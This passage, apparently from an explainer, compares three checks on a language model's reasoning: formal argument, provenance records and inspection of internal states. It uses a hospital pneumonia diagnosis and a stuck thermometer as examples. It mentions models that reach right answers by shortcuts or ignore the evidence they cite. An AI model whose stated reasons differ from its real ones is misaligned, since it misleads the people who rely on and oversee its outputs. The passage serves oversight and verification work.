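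| Catches | A true conclusion from a false premise or an invalid step | A correct guess that software has filed as an observation | A right answer that came from a shortcut or an unusual route |
| Fails when | The system used other reasons, or the formal statement is the wrong one | A trusted source is broken, or a label is wrong | Researchers can't interpret the states, the fault is outside the model, or the normal reason was bad |

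Each of these checks can catch problems that the others miss. Suppose a hospital's language model diagnoses a patient with pneumonia and cites a cloudy area in her left lung. The stated argument may be medically sound, but tracing its provenance might show that the cloudy area came from another language model's summary rather than a radiologist's report. If it did come from the radiologist, an intervention can test whether the model used the report at all or would have made the same diagnosis from her age alone.

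Examining the network does not reveal that the thermometer is stuck. An explicit argument includes the premise that the thermometer works, and a provenance record shows which thermometer was used and when someone last tested it. Neither establishes that the thermometer works, so someone still has to test it.
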